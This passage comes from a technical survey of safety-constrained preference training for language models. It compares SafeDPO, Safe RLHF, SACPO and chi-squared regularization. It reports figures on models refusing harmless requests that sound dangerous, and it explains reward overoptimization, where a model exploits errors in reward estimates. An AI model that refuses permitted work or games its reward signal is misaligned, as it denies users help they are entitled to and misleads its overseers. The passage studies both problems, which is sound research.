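Human annotators judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9% helpful, almost the same as for Safe RLHF (93.2% and 49.7%). For the reference model, the figures were 43% and 86.8%. This drop in helpfulness is weak evidence of over-caution, because the annotators were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness. For example, a refusal to explain how to abuse a pet without being caught counted as unhelpful, although no harmless response could have given the user what they asked for.

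### Refusals of harmless requests

XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusals, avoids this ambiguity. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game, and 200 prompts that really are unsafe. Kim, Kim and colleagues counted both full and partial refusals:

| Training method | Harmless requests refused | Harmless responses to unsafe requests |
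|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness only | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on pairs with a safe preferred response | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO for harmlessness only | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO prevented 31 more harmful responses than Safe RLHF and refused 23 more harmless requests. Wachi, Tran and colleagues had criticized Safe RLHF for exaggerated caution, but it refused only two more harmless requests than SACPO, too small a difference to support that criticism. Every method probably refuses ordinary requests much less often, since the harmless requests tested here were chosen to sound dangerous.

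Kim, Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's refusals to its ban on every unsafe response. They ran XSTest only with $\Delta = 10$, so the large safety margin could also be responsible. Repeating the test with $\Delta = 0$ would help separate the two explanations. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the KL weight, because the methods differ in their objectives and starting models.

The closed-form solution shows how cost errors and the two weights interact. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen computer process. The reference model refuses 1% of the time, and answering earns a reward 2 higher than refusing, but the cost model wrongly gives the answer a cost 1 higher than the refusal. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model refuses 0.4% of the time when $\lambda = 1$, 17% when $\lambda = 5$ and 97% when $\lambda = 10$. If the cost model rated both responses as equally harmless,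 raising $\lambda$ would not increase refusals.

A weaker KL penalty makes this mistake worse. With $\lambda = 5$, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the refusal rate from 17% to 80%. In the three-action example, where the scores were accurate, lowering $\beta$ reduced refusals. A weaker penalty can therefore raise or lower the refusal rate, depending on whether the penalty was keeping the model from a good answer or from acting on a bad cost estimate.

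Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer an explanation for why models refuse harmless requests. When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, it also learns to associate refusal with harmless wording in them, so it refuses harmless requests with similar wording. Their proposed remedy takes this wording into account during safety training, which could reduce mistaken refusals without lowering the weight on real harm.

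The trade-off can also be set when the model is used. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the base model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates a response. This makes the level of caution easier to adjust, but if the cost model scores a harmless answer as harmful, the method would still lean toward refusal.

### Chi-squared instead of KL

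Reward estimates can be wrong too, and a model can learn to exploit the errors, which researchers call overoptimization. When Kim, Kim and colleagues used score models almost identical to those used to train Safe RLHF, Safe RLHF scored 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3. With other graders, including GPT-4, Safe RLHF lost this advantage.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to prevent overoptimization. Their argument uses a version of the earlier coverage coefficient that averages the ratio over the new policy's responses instead of taking its largest value:

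$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose a policy gives 10% probability to a response that the reference model produces once in a million tries. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is only about 1.06, but its coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ is about 10,000. The chi-squared divergence equals $C^\pi - 1$, so a penalty on it directly discourages policies whose rewards are hard to estimate.

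Their method, $\chi$PO, combines a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty and requires changing only one line of DPO. As before, $z$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With half the chi-squared divergence added to the KL divergence, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta\,(z + \log z) = r(x,y) - \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

Under KL alone, $z$ grows exponentially with the reward estimate, but under the combined penalty it grows roughly in proportion once $z$ is large. Suppose a worthless response has a probability of 0.1% under the reference model, and the reward model overrates it by 3. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy produces this response 29% of the time under KL alone and about 0.5% of the time under the combined penalty.

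Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that $\chi$PO can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly. This is compatible with the complaint that divergence penalties are too conservative, because the two arguments concern different errors. A stronger penalty helps when a rare response has an inflated score, but it makes the policy too cautious when the rare response really is better. In the three-action example with $\beta = 1$ and a cost limit of 0.1, adding the chi-squared term raises the refusal rate from 62% to 77%, because the careful answer is rare in the reference model.

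The guarantee also covers only reward. It assumes that each response has an underlying score that determines how often people prefer it. The researchers prove that no method can give the same kind of guarantee for preferences in general. Their experiment compared $\chi$PO with DPO on summarization, a task without a cost limit. Applying the penalty to $r - \lambda c$ would also discourage rare responses whose cost is underestimated, but it would not guarantee that the policy's true cost is within the limit. SACPO's two-step training would no longer be exact with this penalty. One-shot dualization could still work, since Huang, Li and colleagues show that their approach extends to other $f$-divergences.
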